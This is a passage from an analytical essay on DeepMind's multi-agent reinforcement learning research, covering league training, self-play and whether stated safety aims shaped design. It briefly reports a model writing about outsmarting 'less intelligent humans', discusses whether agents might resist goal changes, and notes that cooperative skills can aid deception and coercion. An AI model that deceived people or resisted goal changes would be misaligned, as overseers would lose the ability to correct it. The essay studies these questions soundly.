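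Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the company trained its agent in a league "pretty similar to what they used for AlphaStar". According to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, the league held more than 100 agents with different goals, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. This variety was meant to stop the final agent from specialising in one kind of opponent. Heron's case is stronger evidence of spillover from multi-agent research than Waymo's because Darcey said that Heron used the league method itself.

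Darcey also describes what looks like an autocurriculum. Once all the agents had learned standard manoeuvres, their fights tended to end in draws. The agents that kept winning had learned to shoot head-on as the two aircraft first approached each other. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and a human pilot wouldn't use it. Darcey expected trouble if the agent ever flew beside a human wingman and relied on the same behaviour.

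Heron combined the league with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017. The company's first algorithm had stopped producing improvements early in 2020, and progress resumed after the switch to PPO.

The runner-up, Lockheed Martin, used a similar method. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that their agent trained against itself and thirty other opponents, including its own earlier versions, and met the difficult ones more often. They capped any one opponent's share of the games at 11.7 per cent and guaranteed each at least 0.2 per cent. This method is close to AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play. They cite a paper co-written by Wojciech Czarnecki, of the AlphaStar team, in support of the approach, but that paper came out in 2021, after the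 competition, so it is unlikely to be the source of the method.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the trials, had a third version. In its training program, the Coliseum, the newest agent plays frozen earlier ones, facing the stronger ones more often, and joins them once it wins often enough. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) report in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the laboratory started the project behind it in 2018, before DeepMind announced AlphaStar. They cite AlphaStar only as an example of RL beating human experts, so this too is a background citation.

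Three groups in the same competition trained agents against frozen predecessors, but Heron is the only one known to have modelled its league on AlphaStar's. Heron could probably have found some form of this training without AlphaStar. Its agent beat Lockheed's 16–4 in the final, but the agents also differed in their learning algorithms and rewards, so the score doesn't measure the value of Heron's larger league. Both agents beat the human pilot 5–0.

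Still, the trials are a better example than Waymo for critics who worry about what game research ends up being used for. As Pope and colleagues note, they prepared for a larger DARPA programme that later flew full-size aircraft.

### Drone racing

League training has had more encouraging results in drone racing, its best-measured use outside video games. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small racing drones that reach 22 metres a second. They describe their method as "inspired by" AlphaStar's league and by fictitious self-play, which makes this a case of stated use. One of them, Markus Wulfmeier, did most of his work on the paper while at Google DeepMind.

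Each drone's policy trained against its own past versions and a fixed set of policies that had learned in other ways, some of them alone on the track. The league had no exploiters. Geles and colleagues then compared five training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races:

| Training | Average lap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alone on the track | 4.93 s | fastest, but failed to finish most races |
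| Four agents learning together | 5.02 s | crashed often against unfamiliar opponents |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 s | completed about 80% of the race on average |
| League | 4.96 s | highest completion |

(The fifth was a league with a simpler network, which often flew into gates.) Overall, the league halved collisions compared with training alone, but added 0.03 seconds a lap.

The fairest way to measure what AlphaStar might have contributed is to compare the league with fictitious self-play, a much older method. When four copies of the same policy raced one another, drones trained by either method completed about 90 per cent of the race. League-trained drones did better in more crowded races and against unfamiliar opponents, although their completion fell to 56 per cent with eight drones. The comparison also somewhat favours the league, because the test opponents included policies trained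 alone and policies trained in independent groups, and the league had used both kinds as training opponents.

The drones also did well in real races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the drone always finished, while Schaepper completed 53 per cent of the distance on average. He usually trailed and took more risks to catch up. These results come from only a few races against one pilot, and the drones got their exact positions from a motion-capture system while he flew by video.

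Geles and colleagues acknowledge that policies trained alone took first place most often, so a team that cared only about winning might not choose the league. The borrowed method made their agents safer but slightly slower. For defenders of DeepMind's research, this result is better evidence than AlphaStar's own win rates because it measures crashes rather than wins.

### DeepMind's later systems

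DeepMind's later agents and models have weaker links to the game projects than their shared origin suggests:

| System | How it works | Link to the game projects | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA (2024) | follows English instructions in commercial video games, mainly by imitating human players | the announcement mentions AlphaStar as part of DeepMind's history with games | background citation |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | adds Gemini, Google's language model, which also sets and scores practice tasks | XLand generated and selected tasks automatically too | resemblance |
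| Genie (2024) | a network trained on video generates playable worlds | several of AdA's developers worked on it, including Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel | shared people |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Gemini rewrites computer programs and an automatic scorer decides which to keep | it maintains a population, as PBT does | resemblance |
| Gemini (2023) | a general language model that also handles images and sound | Vinyals became one of its technical leads | shared people |

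Genie is arguably the closest successor to XLand. Both aim to give agents more worlds than people could design by hand, and when DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it cited its earlier environments for open-ended learning as part of the motivation. Genie kept XLand's aim but needed different technology, because it learns from video how to generate worlds, whereas XLand assembled them by rule from ramps, floors and objects.

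The first SIMA moved further from XLand's approach by learning from recordings of people playing, whereas the XLand agents had learned by trial and error to satisfy logical formulas. SIMA 2 used trial and error again, but only after a language model had supplied most of its general knowledge.

AlphaEvolve evolves the text of programs instead of copying network weights and settings as PBT does, and its developers credit older evolutionary methods, including a 2015 algorithm called MAP-Elites. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of Gemini's training, which cut the total time by about 1 per cent, so a link to PBT would matter a great deal to the question of acceleration.

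Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that Gemini would combine strengths of systems like AlphaGo with those of large language models. AlphaGo played a two-player board game with the help of search. His remark supports a link between Gemini and game-playing RL, but not a link to leagues, PBT or XLand.

No frontier developer appears to have reported using a league or population-based training for its main model. The closest published case is probably OpenAI's GPT-Red, but it is an automated attacker used to make other models more secure. Companies now publish little about training, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that they don't use these methods.

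### Where the people went

Igor Babuschkin, Manuel Kroiss, Toby Pohlen and Yuhuai Wu, all of whom DeepMind listed on the AlphaStar team in January 2019, were among the twelve founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023. Nat McAleese, a co-author of the XLand paper, later worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Jaderberg, who led the Capture the Flag project, went to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind.

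The xAI founders are the most striking case, because they had run RL on a very large scale and xAI later put a lot of computing into RL for its Grok models. But DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory without any such founders, also trained its models with large-scale RL. xAI hasn't reported using a league, the unusual technique that would have pointed to AlphaStar. McAleese's move to OpenAI is even harder to interpret because he had worked in between on DeepMind's language models, which was closer to what OpenAI was building.

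Vinyals's career illustrates another problem: knowledge can also move into multi-agent research from other fields. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals* introduces him as a researcher already known for machine translation and *sequence-to-sequence learning*, in which a network turns one sequence, such as an English sentence, into another. He had worked earlier at Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. So when he took a leading role on Gemini, he was partly returning to his old subject.

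### Self-play for language models

Since 2025, researchers have used self-play to make language models better at reasoning, not only more resistant to attack. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, is a good example. A single model invents programming problems and then tries to solve them, with no problems written by people. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model, acting as proposer, writes a short program and an input for it. A computer runs the program to get the correct output.
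2. One of the three pieces is hidden. Acting as solver, the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write a program that fits several examples.
3. The computer checks the answers, and the solver gets a reward for each correct one.
4. The proposer gets a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. RL updates the one network on both roles.

If the solver's success rate is $\bar r$, the proposer's reward is

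$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts at each problem, the rewards look like this:

| Correct answers | Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

The proposer does best when it sets problems that the solver can barely solve. XLand's task filter served much the same purpose by rejecting tasks that were too easy or too hard.

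A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 5.0 points on coding tests and 15.2 on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. The average gain across both subjects rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. A version based on Llama instead wrote about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues flagged as a safety concern.

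The later work credits both AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's research from the early 2000s on pairing a program that sets problems with one that solves them. AlphaZero came out of DeepMind's Go programme, not its multi-agent research. The later work resembles XLand but did not derive from it.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trains a language model on simple games by plain self-play, against current copies of itself rather than a league of frozen players. After practising only a small version of poker, a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 8.6 per cent in mathematics and 8.4 per cent in general reasoning. The paper's link to Google DeepMind is a co-author, Natasha Jaques, who has worked there. Meta's *Self-play SWE-RL* (2025) has a coding agent insert bugs into real software and then repair them. The agent gained 10.4 points on one standard test of software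 repair and 7.8 on a harder one. The method slightly resembles AlphaStar's exploiters, because one role looks for what the other can't handle.

Some of these gains may owe less to self-play than they seem to. *Absolute Zero* and *SPIRAL* got their main results with Qwen models. Another 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, found that a Qwen model improved by about 21 points on a mathematics test after RL with random rewards, while other model families mostly did not improve. A gain on Qwen is therefore strong evidence for self-play only if it exceeds the gain from random rewards.

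### Two predictions

In January 2019 DeepMind wrote that AlphaStar's model "will help" with problems such as translation, language modelling and visual representations. The model had an LSTM (an older kind of network with a running memory) at its core, along with a transformer and a pointer network. Most of the large language models that followed are transformers without the other two parts. Google researchers had introduced the transformer in 2017, for translation, and OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model built from it, three weeks after DeepMind's post. Even DeepMind's own large language model Gopher, which it described in 2021, was a fairly standard transformer.

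The prediction was therefore wrong about network design, and in the known cases StarCraft research borrowed from language research. AlphaGo had shown three years before AlphaStar that imitation followed by RL works well at scale, which weakens the looser claim that researchers learned this from AlphaStar.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made the second prediction in July 2021. He called XLand "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI", meaning a proof of concept, as OpenAI's first GPT model had been for language. He expected that two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more computing power would produce a much more capable agent of the same kind, the equivalent of GPT-3.

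DeepMind published one more paper in this line of work, on AdA, in January 2023, and its results improved with scale. But DeepMind had already begun trying another approach. In May 2022 it published Gato, a single transformer that learned hundreds of games, robot movements and other tasks mostly by imitation, and SIMA followed two years later. The agents that now write software and break into computer systems started as language models, which developers trained first on enormous amounts of text and then to follow instructions. From 2024, RL on problems with checkable answers made these models much better at long chains of reasoning, first in OpenAI's o1 and then in DeepSeek's R1. Developers extended the training to tasks that involve using tools.

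Kokotajlo was right that capable, goal-directed agents were coming, and his timing was not bad. He was mostly wrong about how they would be developed, because their broad abilities came from training on text instead of in generated worlds.

One part of XLand's approach, training an agent on a huge variety of tasks so that it copes with new ones, has a close parallel in DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, which describes RL in more than 1,800 artificially generated environments. The resemblance doesn't establish influence, because an engineer with a language model that can use tools would have an obvious reason to try this without having heard of XLand. It is still a more promising place to look for a deeper influence than leagues are.

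### How far ahead DeepMind was

Self-play and fictitious play were decades old by 2017. Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951, and TD-Gammon used self-play in 1992, so DeepMind can have led only in what it added to them. OpenAI was working on the same problems and had a self-play agent for one-on-one Dota 2 in August 2017 and a team of five, OpenAI Five, in June 2018. OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against past versions.

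The dates below are those of first publication or announcement. Matching one method to another takes some judgement, so the leads are rough:

| DeepMind's work | Closest independent work | DeepMind's lead |
|---|---|---|
| PBT, November 2017 | Google Brain evolved image classifiers by copying networks with their weights and altering learning rates, March 2017 | none, about eight months behind |
| Capture the Flag, July 2018 | OpenAI Five, June 2018 | none, about a week behind |
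| AlphaStar beats professionals, January 2019 | OpenAI Five beats the Dota 2 world champions, April 2019 | about three months |
| Agents trained to beat a particular opponent, January 2019 | Gleave and colleagues' adversarial policies, May 2019 | about four months |
| League with fixed roles, October 2019 | none known | unknown |
| XLand's generated tasks, July 2021 | POET, from Uber, which made harder obstacle courses as its walkers improved, January 2019 | none, about two and a half years behind |

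These comparisons leave out important differences. Google Brain was mainly searching for network designs, while PBT was a simpler tool that other teams could adopt more easily. OpenAI Five read the game state directly, while the Capture the Flag agents had to work from pixels. XLand was also far larger and more varied than POET. But in every case except the league with fixed roles, another group reached the central idea before DeepMind or within a few months of it. In September 2019, 14 months after Capture the Flag, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to use tools through competition, without the evolved rewards used in Capture the Flag.

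DeepMind also drew on outside research. AdA's method of choosing tasks by regret builds on earlier work by researchers at Berkeley, Facebook and University College London.

DeepMind's originality is clearest in the league with fixed roles, but its lead there is also the hardest to estimate. The most similar known later leagues, Tencent's and Heron's, both followed AlphaStar, so neither shows how long an independent group would have needed. It could have been a year, since the adversarial-policy researchers already had half the idea, or much longer, since few people had a reason to use that much computing on StarCraft. In the acceleration formula, $L$ may therefore be large for the league, but $p$, the chance that frontier systems use it, looks small. Self-play in general has a high $p$ and a small $L$, because language-model developers do use it but would have had it without DeepMind's projects.

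## Whether the stated safety purpose changed what was built

DeepMind twice claimed a safety benefit for AlphaStar, but such a claim is easy to add to an announcement. A safety purpose affected the work if, without it, the researchers would have chosen a different objective, environment, evaluation or way of releasing the results.

In other projects from the same period, the stated safety purpose clearly changed what was built or released. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built small puzzles in which the agent's reward leaves out something people care about. In one, the agent earns reward for reaching a goal, but a hidden score also deducts points if the agent pushes a box into a corner where the box gets stuck. A team that only wanted capable agents would have had no use for the hidden score. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for most of 2019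 because it feared misuse.

However, a project can fail the test even if its safety motives were sincere. If a wish to win and a concern for safety both favour the same design, removing either one leaves the design unchanged. Still, a team with no interest in safety would have built the same thing.

### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that their results bring AI "closer to the goal of human-level intelligence", and they stated no safety aim in the preprint. They explained the work's value similarly in the 2019 announcement, where they said they thought multi-agent training can advance AI development and produce robust agents that can team up with people.

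DeepMind trained the agents to win matches in an existing shooter, which it altered to look less violent while keeping the rules of play. The new look may have made the research easier to show to the public, but it didn't change what the agents had to learn.

The evaluation looks more like safety work, but Jaderberg and colleagues give another reason for it. They had the agents play alongside unfamiliar teammates, including people, and had two professional testers search for weaknesses, as a safety team might have done. Their stated aim was to build agents with general skills that would hold up when the map, the number of players or the teammates changed. Researchers already studied this problem under the name *ad hoc team play*.

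The tournament also did not test whether an agent would follow a human's instructions or stop doing something when asked, which is probably what a safety team would have most wanted to know. People could not communicate with their teammates, and the agents had no channel for receiving requests.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind put its January 2019 remarks on safety near the end of the announcement, after suggesting uses in weather prediction, climate modelling and language. It pointed out that StarCraft professionals had easily beaten earlier AI systems by provoking mistakes. It argued that the league finds the approaches "least likely to go wrong", and that this could help in fields such as energy.

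This claim was consistent with DeepMind's earlier writing on safety. In September 2018 its safety researchers had named robustness as one of three main areas of technical AI safety, along with specifying the right goal and being able to monitor and control a system.

But in the league, to "go wrong" meant only to lose to another member, because DeepMind drew the January agents from the league's Nash equilibrium, its least exploitable mixture of players. For the final version, Vinyals and colleagues rewarded late wins as much as early ones, so that the reward would accurately reflect the goal of winning. Unlike in the gridworlds, the reward included everything the designers cared about, so AlphaStar could not win in a way they would have considered unsafe.

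In October, DeepMind repeated the hope more firmly, writing that the techniques "will help further the safety and robustness of AI systems". Vinyals and colleagues do not make this claim in the accompanying *Nature* paper. They come closest in the conclusion, where they remark that agents in the real world may meet unexpected strategies or complex edge cases. They mention personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots, but their point is that general-purpose learning algorithms could have a large effect on such problems.

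DeepMind's aim of winning at StarCraft explains most of the league's design. Vinyals and colleagues present the league as a way to avoid the cycles that occur in self-play and to bring in a wide range of strategies. DeepMind adds that even fictitious self-play had not produced strong agents. Robustness was part of winning too, since DeepMind used human games partly to make the agents robust against the way people were likely to play.

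Some design choices fit this explanation less well. A ladder rating depends on average results, but league training concentrated on each main agent's worst match-ups, and Vinyals and colleagues measured how exploitable whole leagues were. They also tested the main agents against opponents that were trained outside the league and played 17 hand-chosen strategies, including the cannon rush. The main agents got better at beating these opponents during training. A safety researcher would approve of these choices, but a team preparing to play professionals also has reason to look for weaknesses, because professionals study their opponents and repeat whatever works.

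The most direct test of DeepMind's safety claim would have been to let skilled people play the final agent repeatedly while trying to exploit it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their ladder games did not measure this. They had practical reasons for using anonymous accounts, but a team whose main concern was safety would probably have run the repeated-play test as well.

DeepMind's work on energy shows that a safety purpose can change a system's design. In 2018 DeepMind and Google let an AI system directly control the cooling of Google's data centres. The engineers restricted the conditions in which it could operate, even though this reduced the energy savings. A local control system checked the AI's instructions against the operators' safety limits, and the operators could take back control at any time. In AlphaStar, by contrast, nobody accepted a lower win rate for safety. The cap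 on its actions may have weakened it, but the cap was meant to make matches with people fair.

### XLand and AdA

Earlier agents, including DeepMind's own Capture the Flag and StarCraft agents, had to train from scratch for each new game. DeepMind introduced XLand to address this. Its stated purpose was general capability, and the environment and the objective both follow from that purpose.

One part of the evaluation has a link to safety research. Stooke and colleagues compared their percentile measure to *risk-sensitive* RL, in which researchers look at how much an agent's rewards vary to find safer solutions. But they applied the idea to variation between tasks and were concerned with an agent's breadth, and an agent that fails a task in XLand only scores zero.

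Another experiment could have come from a safety paper. Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal partway through 500 simple tasks, which had never happened in training. The agent then did almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had wiped at the moment of the change, so it apparently had no difficulty dropping the old goal.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI system might resist having its goals changed, as some people worry. The agents received their goal as an input at every step and could not foresee or prevent a change to it. Stooke and colleagues present the result as robustness to changing goals. They could have made it a safety experiment by giving the agent a chance to block the change, perhaps by moving an object, and checking whether it did.

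After agents fell into inescapable chasms, Stooke and colleagues went on to study how quickly extra training improved scores on the hand-designed tasks. A team concerned with safety might instead have added such traps to the training worlds and measured whether the agents became more careful in general.

AdA's developers wanted an agent that adapts quickly to new tasks, and the hidden rules, repeated trials and selection of tasks by regret all serve that aim. A wrong combination can destroy an object the agent needs, but the environment resets after each trial, so an early mistake wastes only a few seconds and provides useful information. Bold experiments are therefore a good strategy, and AdA has little reason to learn caution. This training suits fast learning but would be poor preparation for situations in which a mistake is permanent.

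### What DeepMind released

For AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues published the training recipe and recordings of the online games. They did not list the trained agents among the available materials or explain the omission. Four of the researchers had also filed a provisional patent application on the work.

DeepMind published its league training method but did not release the trained StarCraft agents. Under a safety policy, it would probably have done the reverse. The agents could only play StarCraft, so releasing them would have carried little risk. If league training might speed up dangerous AI, DeepMind should have withheld the method, but it published enough detail for Tencent to start rebuilding it within about a year. Commercial interests, the difficulty of packaging such a large system, or simple convention could each explain the choice better than safety does.

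DeepMind did not release XLand, and outside researchers later built a much simpler open version called XLand-MiniGrid. No safety reason for keeping XLand private appears to be on record. Either the software's size and expense or the advantage it gave DeepMind over other laboratories would be reason enough not to release it.

### Cooperation as the subject

Some of the same researchers also worked on projects mainly about how agents treat one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) is a research agenda by Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, and several DeepMind researchers. Two of them, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, had worked on Capture the Flag. Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation problems as those in which agents look for ways to improve their joint welfare, and divide the abilities this requires into understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and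 building institutions such as rules and reputations.

Unlike the game papers, this agenda includes a section on its own possible harms. Dafoe and colleagues describe three:

- *Exclusion and collusion.* Agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders, as companies do when they fix prices.
- *Coercion.* Skills that help agents cooperate can also help them deceive or threaten. An agent that understands what others believe is better at misleading them, and one that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat.
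- *Dependence on conflict.* Successful cooperation sometimes needs punishment or competition, so researchers can't always develop one without the other.

Cooperative skill is dual-use, a concern similar to Critch's worry that machines might cooperate in ways that leave people out. Dafoe and colleagues reply that when everyone improves, the harmful part of that skill should mostly cancel out, while the useful part adds up.

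Suppose two companies' agents are dividing a saving of $10 million. If both agents become better at bluffing, each company may still end up with $5 million. If both become better at finding joint savings, the total might rise to $14 million, or $7 million each.

The argument is plausible but depends on a few conditions. If only one agent improves at bluffing, it gains at the other's expense. If the agents make threats and sometimes carry them out, the resulting damage isn't offset by gains elsewhere. And if they find their extra $4 million by colluding to raise prices, their customers may lose $6 million, for a net loss of $2 million. Outsiders matter most here because they have no agent of their own whose skill could also improve.

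In their work on how to choose between research projects in this field, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argue for *differential progress*. They say researchers should favour skills that help agents cooperate more than they help them exploit others. A tool that lets an agent prove it is telling the truth would probably do well by this standard. A general improvement in predicting what others believe would do worse, because it would help a liar about as much as an honest agent. Tests could also count the effects on people outside the agreement. These proposals are sensible, but it is often hard to know in advance how people will use a skill.

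### Melting Pot

DeepMind announced Melting Pot, a set of tests for multi-agent RL, in July 2021, the same month as XLand. Its developers included Leibo, Graepel and Charles Beattie, who had worked on Capture the Flag, and John Agapiou and Alexander Vezhnevets, who had worked on AlphaStar. They wanted to know how agents behave around others they had not trained with. The first version had more than 80 test scenarios, many of which involve *mixed motives*, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

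In a game called *Clean Up*, seven players collect apples from an orchard and earn a point for each one. Apples grow only if the nearby river is fairly clean, and pollution keeps building up. Cleaning the river earns nothing and takes time away from collecting apples, so each player would prefer that someone else do it.

One scenario puts four agents from the group being tested, the *focal* agents, with three *background* agents that never clean. The developers of the focal agents may train them in Clean Up however they like, but not against these particular background agents. The score is the average reward of the focal agents:

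$$S=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}R_i,$$

where $F$ is the set of focal agents and $R_i$ is the number of points agent $i$ collects. Here are some invented results:

| What the focal agents do | Their points | Score | Points per background agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cleans | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One cleans all the time | 0, 40, 40, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| They take turns cleaning | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 40 |

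Which behaviour counts as good depends on the objective. If the aim were to beat the background agents, as in StarCraft, the first row would be the best result, because the focal agents would draw 5–5 in a ruined orchard rather than lose 30–40 as in the other rows. Melting Pot instead gives a higher score for keeping the orchard alive, even though free riders benefit.

Melting Pot's stated purpose also shaped its environment and evaluation, if that purpose is taken to be studying social behaviour. A team interested only in winning would have had little reason to include a river that someone has to clean for everyone's benefit, or to vary whether the focal agents are the majority or a small minority among unfamiliar agents.

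It is less clear whether that purpose counts as safety. The developers presented Melting Pot mainly as a test of generalisation to new social situations. Its score also does not reward fairness, as the last two rows show, or count what happens to the background agents. In a scenario based on the *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, a focal agent that meets unconditional cooperators can score well by exploiting them. A high score is evidence of social skill, which may or may not make an agent safer.

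Melting Pot also built on Capture the Flag, whose agents had already played with unfamiliar teammates and opponents. It mainly added conflicting interests, a score other than winning, and a large number of standard tests. Leibo, Graepel and Beattie worked on both projects, so some of what they learned from Capture the Flag, a capabilities project, probably helped research on cooperation. That would be the kind of educational benefit Critch had in mind, though the overlap in researchers doesn't prove it. DeepMind released Melting Pot openly, so anyone could use it to test agents.

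### The 2026 funding call

By 2026 DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, was describing groups of agents as a safety problem in their own right. On 11 June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for outside researchers. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder; the Cooperative AI Foundation; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is supporting the programme. Applications closed on 8 August, with awards due in the autumn. The call covers four areas:

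- *Testbeds:* realistic environments in which researchers can repeat experiments, such as virtual marketplaces and workflows that involve several organisations.
- *Agent networks:* how the abilities of a group emerge and grow, how networks fail, and how to detect dangerous properties that appear only in the group.
- *Infrastructure:* attempts to break the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation or make commitments.
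- *Oversight:* ways to monitor large numbers of agents in use and limit the harm they do together.

Companies would want some of this work even without safety concerns, because agents that buy and sell things for customers need reliable ways to identify one another. Research on how a group's abilities grow could also help someone build a more powerful group. But detecting dangerous group behaviour and limiting collective harm would make little sense as priorities without a safety purpose. The programme therefore passes the test more clearly than any of the game projects, although how much of the money goes to work that companies would not otherwise have funded will be clear only from the grants themselves.

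The call has the same subject as the earlier research but hardly any of its methods, and it does not mention leagues, self-play or population-based training. Google DeepMind also writes that for the past decade it has focused on making *individual* models more capable, helpful and safe. If the company saw AlphaStar's league as an early contribution to multi-agent safety, this would have been a natural place to say so. The announcement is short, however, so the omission is only weak evidence that it did not.

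DeepMind's recent papers follow a similar pattern. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence might first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They propose having the agents trade in controlled markets with audits, reputations and human oversight, ideas that come mostly from economics and regulation. *AI Agent Traps*, which Google DeepMind cites as recent work, is about agents' weaknesses in hostile environments. AlphaStar's exploiter agents also looked for weaknesses, but that similarity is too general to show that the paper drew on AlphaStar.

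The case for continuity is better with Melting Pot. Leibo, Vezhnevets and Agapiou later helped develop Concordia, a program that simulates social situations with agents based on language models. A 2024 competition used Concordia to test how well such agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and varied whether the tested agents were in the majority, as Melting Pot had. DeepMind researchers therefore carried over a method of evaluation from the project whose subject was social behaviour.

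### Sincere hope, publicity or afterthought

The safety statements about AlphaStar have at least three possible explanations. DeepMind may have hoped that league training would make AI safer. It may have wanted good publicity. Or the researchers may have built the league to win and noticed the possible safety benefit afterwards.

There are several reasons to think the stated safety purpose was sincere. The argument that exploiters improve robustness is coherent, DeepMind's safety researchers were working on robustness at the time, and the January wording was cautious. The firmer October wording might reflect real progress, since by then the league included agents trained only to find flaws.

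DeepMind made the safety claims in announcements for a wide audience, and Vinyals and colleagues left them out of the scientific paper, which gives some support to the view that the claims were publicity. But scientists often leave speculation out of papers, and reviewers may ask them to. DeepMind's announcements also contain many hopes that have nothing to do with safety.

The safety claim seems most likely to have been an afterthought, given the order of events. When DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, opened StarCraft II to researchers in August 2017, they presented it as a new and difficult challenge for RL. The safety claim came 17 months later, in a list of other possible uses for the methods. The other two explanations could also be true, since people can sincerely believe in a benefit they noticed late and still be glad to advertise it.

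The published documents aren't enough to determine whether the stated safety purpose changed what was built. They don't record which projects DeepMind turned down, what its safety researchers advised, or whether anybody argued for keeping a method secret. Safety concerns could also have influenced decisions that the test doesn't cover, such as whom to hire or whether to study groups of agents at all. Project proposals written before the work began would be much better evidence, especially if they showed that someone had changed a design or delayed a release because of a safety concern.
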